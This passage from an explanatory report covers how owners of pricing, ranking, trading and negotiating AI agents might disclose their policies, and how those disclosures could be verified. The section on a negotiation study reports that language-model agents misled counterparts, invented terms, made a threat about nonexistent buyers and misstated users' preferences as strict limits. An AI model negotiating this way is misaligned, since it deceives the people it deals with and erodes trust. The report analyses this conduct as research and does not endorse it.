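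Some of the 21 agents may identify themselves even if their developers haven't documented it. The survey also predates the EU duty, so practice may have changed. But platforms that let businesses build their own agents generally left disclosure to those businesses, so a counterpart may get different information from two agents built on the same platform.

### Telling people that an algorithm set the price

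New York requires businesses to tell consumers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. Clark Hill's *NY Algorithmic Pricing Act Withstands First Amendment Challenge* gives the required wording: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data."

Shoppers learn from this notice that a rule exists, but not how to respond to it. *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) reports a whistleblower's claim that a ride-hailing company charged people more when their phone batteries were low. A passenger who read New York's notice wouldn't learn that charging the phone could lower the fare. The notice is also worded the same whether the algorithm raised or lowered the price, so a shopper who got a discount might leave to look for a better deal.

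Shoppers could still use the notice to decide which shops to compare. If many avoided personalised prices, firms would have a reason to abandon them, even though no shopper knew the pricing rule. Whether this happens depends on how people interpret the notice, which is also partly what the legal dispute is about.

The National Retail Federation, a trade association, sued on free speech grounds. New York suspended enforcement during the case, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Now Enforceable in New York*. Federal judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the suit in October 2025 (Stempel, Reuters). The Washington Legal Foundation supported the retailers' appeal in a brief, calling the notice "large and ominous" and arguing that New York hadn't shown that such advertisements harmed the public (*National Retail Federation v. James*, 2026). The privacy group EPIC (2026) filed a brief defending the law in February.

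Some lawmakers have since moved from requiring disclosure to imposing bans. On 12 November 2026, New York City's council voted 44 to 5 to ban businesses from using personal data to charge people different prices for the same product, with exceptions for genuine discounts. Seattle had adopted a ban the month before, and Smalley reports that New Jersey, Connecticut and Maryland have similar laws. New York State's legislature passed its own bill in June, but by mid-November the governor hadn't signed it.

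Bans could also face free speech challenges. In September 2026, a federal judge temporarily blocked part of a New York law that barred landlords from using certain software to set rents. Devlin (2026), in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*, explains that the judge treated the software's price recommendations as commercial speech, so the state had to show a reasonable fit between the restriction and its purpose. She called the decision a "close call", and it was only preliminary.

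### Explaining rankings and reporting trading strategies

The EU requires more explanation of rankings than of prices. Under Article 27 of the Digital Services Act, an online platform that recommends content must state in its terms and conditions which criteria matter most and why. It must also explain any options people have to change them. The platform-to-business regulation requires an online marketplace to give its sellers similar information about how it ranks them. In November 2025, the Commission proposed repealing that regulation as part of a wider simplification of digital law.

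Disclosing the main parameters reveals only part of a rule. A hotel might learn that a booking site considers guest reviews, price and cancellation rates, in that order, but it still couldn't calculate whether cutting its price by €5 would move it up the list. The phone users in Kenya, by contrast, could work out what each change would earn them.

Lawmakers left out such detail partly to prevent exploitation. The platform-to-business regulation doesn't require platforms to reveal their algorithms, or any information that would be reasonably certain to let someone deceive or harm consumers by manipulating search results. This exception makes sense for a ranking that anyone can game with fake reviews, but it's harder to justify when the criterion is something the platform wants sellers to do, such as delivering on time.

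The EU requires much more disclosure for trading algorithms, but only to the authorities, and other traders have no right to see it. Under Article 17 of MiFID II, a firm must notify its supervisor that it uses algorithmic trading. The supervisor can demand a description of the firm's strategies, the limits on its programs, its main risk controls and details of how it tested them.

In October 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered nine companies, including Uber, Walmart and Target, to answer detailed questions about how they use personal data to set prices and pay. A regulator can use such answers to learn whether a practice is widespread before deciding what companies must tell their customers.

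### What companies publish voluntarily

AI developers also publish documents about how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, sets out which instructions take priority when OpenAI, a business using the model and the person talking to it want different things. Anthropic's constitution, rewritten in January 2026, describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. In one of its examples, Claude negotiates for someone and should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests.

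A supplier who believed this could take Claude's factual statements more seriously, but would learn nothing about its opening offer or reservation price, because those depend on the retailer's instructions, which aren't in the constitution.

Some companies also publish system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. Anthropic does this for its own Claude apps, but not for the agents that other businesses build with its models. xAI began publishing the prompts for its chatbot Grok in May 2025, after Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI attributed this to an unauthorised change. Anyone who had relied on an earlier description of Grok's behaviour would have been misled.

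Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026. Under the draft, a model should fail at a task rather than break the rules to complete it, and should let people shut it down. Microsoft hadn't yet used the draft in training, so it described how the company wanted its models to behave rather than how they did.

Developers publish less about how their agents behave. In the survey by Staufer and colleagues, developers of 25 of the 30 agents had disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and only four agents had a safety report that covered the agent itself rather than just the underlying model. Of the topics in the survey, conduct on the web is the closest to a policy towards outsiders. For 16 agents, there was no clear statement about matters such as whether they obeyed a website's instructions to automated visitors. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report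 2026* (2026), transparency about the underlying models also declined in 2025 after improving the year before.

### Why instructions aren't the policy

A company that published every instruction it gave an agent would still not have disclosed the agent's policy, because the prompt is only part of what a language model observes. The same prompt can lead to different offers depending on the conversation, the available tools and the model version. If the model chooses its words at random from a range of likely ones, the offers can differ even when all of these are the same.

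Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, studied one such influence. They ran 11,200 negotiations between language-model agents, using eight models and seven games, such as selling a car or dividing camping supplies. In some negotiations, neither agent could consult its user, and each had its user's preferences in its prompt. In others, one agent could talk privately with its user, played by another language model, and had to ask for those preferences. The user's preferences and the rules of the game were the same in both cases.

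Agents with a user present earned 13.7% more on average. The gain ranged from 36% in a simple sale to almost nothing in two games where players divided several kinds of item. It also varied between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 earned 19% more, while Claude Sonnet 5's 1.7% gain wasn't statistically significant. A counterpart therefore can't infer how one model will react to its user from how another does.

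With a user present, the agents were also roughly twice as likely to mislead the other agent, put unjustified pressure on it or bring in terms that weren't up for negotiation. For example, one agent threatened to go to other buyers, although the game had none. These behaviours were unrelated to how much the agents earned, so Pan and colleagues regard them as failures rather than useful tactics.

The user's messages explain the extra earnings better than they explain the misbehaviour. The gain was 7.0% when the user took part in an opening conversation and was then passive. When the user sent only neutral messages such as "I'll leave it to you", the gain disappeared but the misbehaviour continued. Someone reading the agent's general instructions would have had no reason to expect this.

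The experiment has limits as evidence about disclosure. The agents with a user didn't have the user's preferences in their prompts, so they didn't read the same text as the agents without one. A language model judged which behaviour was misleading, and the counterparts were agents, not people. Still, a firm that tested its negotiator only with fixed instructions could publish accurate results that no longer applied once its sales staff started talking to the agent.

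An agent's own statements about its policy are no safer to rely on. Pan and colleagues also looked for cases in which agents told the other side that a user's mild preference was a strict limit. A human negotiator might do the same to gain an advantage. If counterparts can't distinguish such claims from real limits, they may ignore both, and an agent with a real limit will then lose deals that honest disclosure could have saved.

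### What makes a disclosure credible

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, argues that a statement about transparency still has to be verified, and that outsiders should be able to check and score claims by machine. For a negotiating agent, this would mean running it many times and comparing its behaviour with its published description.

Testing works best for rules with clear limits. Suppose a retailer promises that its purchasing agent will never pay one supplier less than another for the same order. If an auditor runs 300 suitable tests and finds no violation, the auditor can be 95% confident that the agent breaks the promise in fewer than about 1% of such cases. But if the true rate is one in 1,000, 300 tests have only a 26% chance of catching even one violation. The tests must also resemble real use, and Pan and colleagues' results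 suggest including negotiations in which the agent talks to its user.

For a simple limit, the owner can do better than testing by putting an ordinary program between the language model and the counterpart to block any agreement that breaks the limit. A model can fail to follow a limit in its prompt, as when one bought an item for more than it was worth, but it can't send an offer the program blocks. An auditor can also read a few lines of code more easily than predict what a language model will do.

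People can use logs to check whether an agent kept to its policy after deployment. In *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026), people who build systems of several language-model agents say they want records of every action so they can find when and where an error occurred. For a dispute with a counterpart, the log would also have to include the model version, the agent's instructions and any conversation with its user.

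The counterpart shouldn't necessarily see the agent's full log. The private conversation might contain the user's reservation price, which the counterpart could use in the next negotiation. An independent auditor could check the full log and report only whether the agent had broken its published rule. The auditor would need some assurance that the owner hadn't edited the log. For example, the auditor could receive a digital fingerprint of each entry as soon as the agent created the entry, because any later change to the entry would change its fingerprint.

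A counterpart also needs to know whether the tested policy is still in use. The owner could state the version at the start of each negotiation and announce changes in advance. A supplier deciding whether to invest in faster delivery might need several months' notice, while a shopper buying a laptop needs the policy to stay the same only until the sale is complete. If the owner faces a penalty for changing the policy without the promised notice, the disclosure also commits the owner to keeping the policy for that period.

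Giving notice can be difficult when one company supplies the model and another builds the agent. Staufer and colleagues point out that a business using such an agent can't inspect how the underlying model behaves, while the company that provides the platform can't anticipate every use. If the supplier updates the model, the agent's policy can change even though the business has changed nothing. A law that made the business publish its agent's policy would therefore also have to make the supplier announce model updates.

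ChatGPT Agent was the only agent in the survey to attach a cryptographic signature to its requests, which lets a website confirm where a request came from. But the website can't tell from the signature what the agent will pay, or whether it will behave as it did last week.

### Who gains from each kind of disclosure

The options for regulating an agent's policy differ in whom they help. The table compares their likely effects on the counterpart, the user and the wider public.

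| What the owner discloses | Counterpart | User | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full policy | Gains if the owner keeps the same policy | Loses from an exploitable policy; can gain from a firm or conditional one | Gains from fewer failed deals; loses if firms use it to keep prices high |
| Only the aim | Gets a warning, but little help in choosing a reply | Keeps most of its advantage | Learns about conflicts of interest |
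| A guarantee | Avoids the worst terms | Loses some freedom but may attract business | Gains from most guarantees, but can lose from price matching |
| The policy, but only to a regulator | Gains indirectly | Keeps its reservation price secret | Gains if the regulator can find harmful policies |
| A policy designed to withstand publication | Gets a rule it can rely on, with fewer openings to exploit | Loses less than by publishing an ordinary policy | Gains if the policy stays accurate and fair |

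Publishing an agent's full policy is most useful to people who deal with the agent only once, because they can't learn the policy by trial and error. It can also prevent deals from failing because someone offered too little.

The main argument against requiring disclosure is that owners can change their policies before publishing them, as the laptop shop might by switching to a fixed price. Competitors can also read a published policy, so publishing a pricing program that punishes undercutting could keep prices high. Most language models also have no complete rule that a person could read.

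An agent's aim is easier to describe than its policy and usually stays the same after software updates. A buyer who knows that a shopping assistant earns commission from certain brands can discount its recommendations without knowing how it ranks them. The same is true of a trader who wants to push up a price. But people who know only an aim can misjudge the best reply, as many did in Kenya. A law that required firms to disclose only aims could make people more confident without helping them.

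A guarantee is a promise about what an agent won't do to people. The shop could promise that nobody will pay more than €420 for the laptop. The nervous buyer from the earlier example would then pay €420 instead of €440, and the shop could still keep its lowest price secret. One receipt for €421 would prove the shop had broken its promise, whereas checking the bot's whole concession schedule would take many more observations.

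The effect of a guarantee depends on whether it sets a maximum or a minimum price. If the retailer's purchasing agent promises never to pay more than €10 for a box, and that is its true limit, suppliers learn the highest price they can hold out for. A promise to pay at least €8.50 protects suppliers without revealing how much more they could get. Suppliers might still prefer an agent with no minimum that usually pays €9.50, so a guarantee alone is a poor guide to which agent offers the best terms.

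Some guarantees help firms at the public's expense. Suppose two shops sell the same headphones for €100, and one promises to match any lower price. Normally the other shop could win customers by charging €90. If the promise is credible and most customers will use it, the price cut would attract almost nobody and would cost the second shop €10 on every sale. A regulator would therefore have to consider how competitors will respond to a guarantee as well as whether the firm will keep it.

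Disclosure to a regulator avoids this problem because competitors don't see the rule. Bao and colleagues propose that traders register both the code of a trading program and a description in words. The regulator would then approve or reject the program based on experiments or simulations. This goes further than Article 17, which lets supervisors demand information but doesn't require them to approve every strategy. The proposal would cover programs whose owners don't intend to manipulate prices, since a program can distort a market even when it makes no profit.

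A regulator would have to predict how people will react, and a simulation in which every trader is a program might not capture these reactions at all. Announcement effects in laboratory markets suggest that people also react to what they read about algorithms, so the description that traders see may matter as well as the code. A regulator that approves one version of a learning program also has no guarantee that the program will behave the same way a month later. People who deal with an approved agent still have to guess what it will do.

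Policies designed to withstand publication can inform people while giving them less to exploit. In Kenya, a rule designed this way lost less accuracy than an ordinary one when people could read it. A negotiating agent that makes a single fixed offer has the same advantage, because knowing how the agent works doesn't help anyone get a better offer. Owners could accept a disclosure requirement more readily with such policies, and people wouldn't need to spend time looking for weaknesses.

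But such policies can be hard on the people they apply to. If a lender's rule relies on habits that are difficult to change, applicants may understand why the lender refused them a loan but can do little about it. A fixed offer might also lose a sale that a few rounds of haggling would have saved.

This conflict is smaller when the owner wants the behaviour that the rule rewards. The purchasing agent that pays less after a late delivery isn't vulnerable in the way a lender's scoring rule is, because a supplier that reads the policy and does everything it can to get the higher price will deliver on time.
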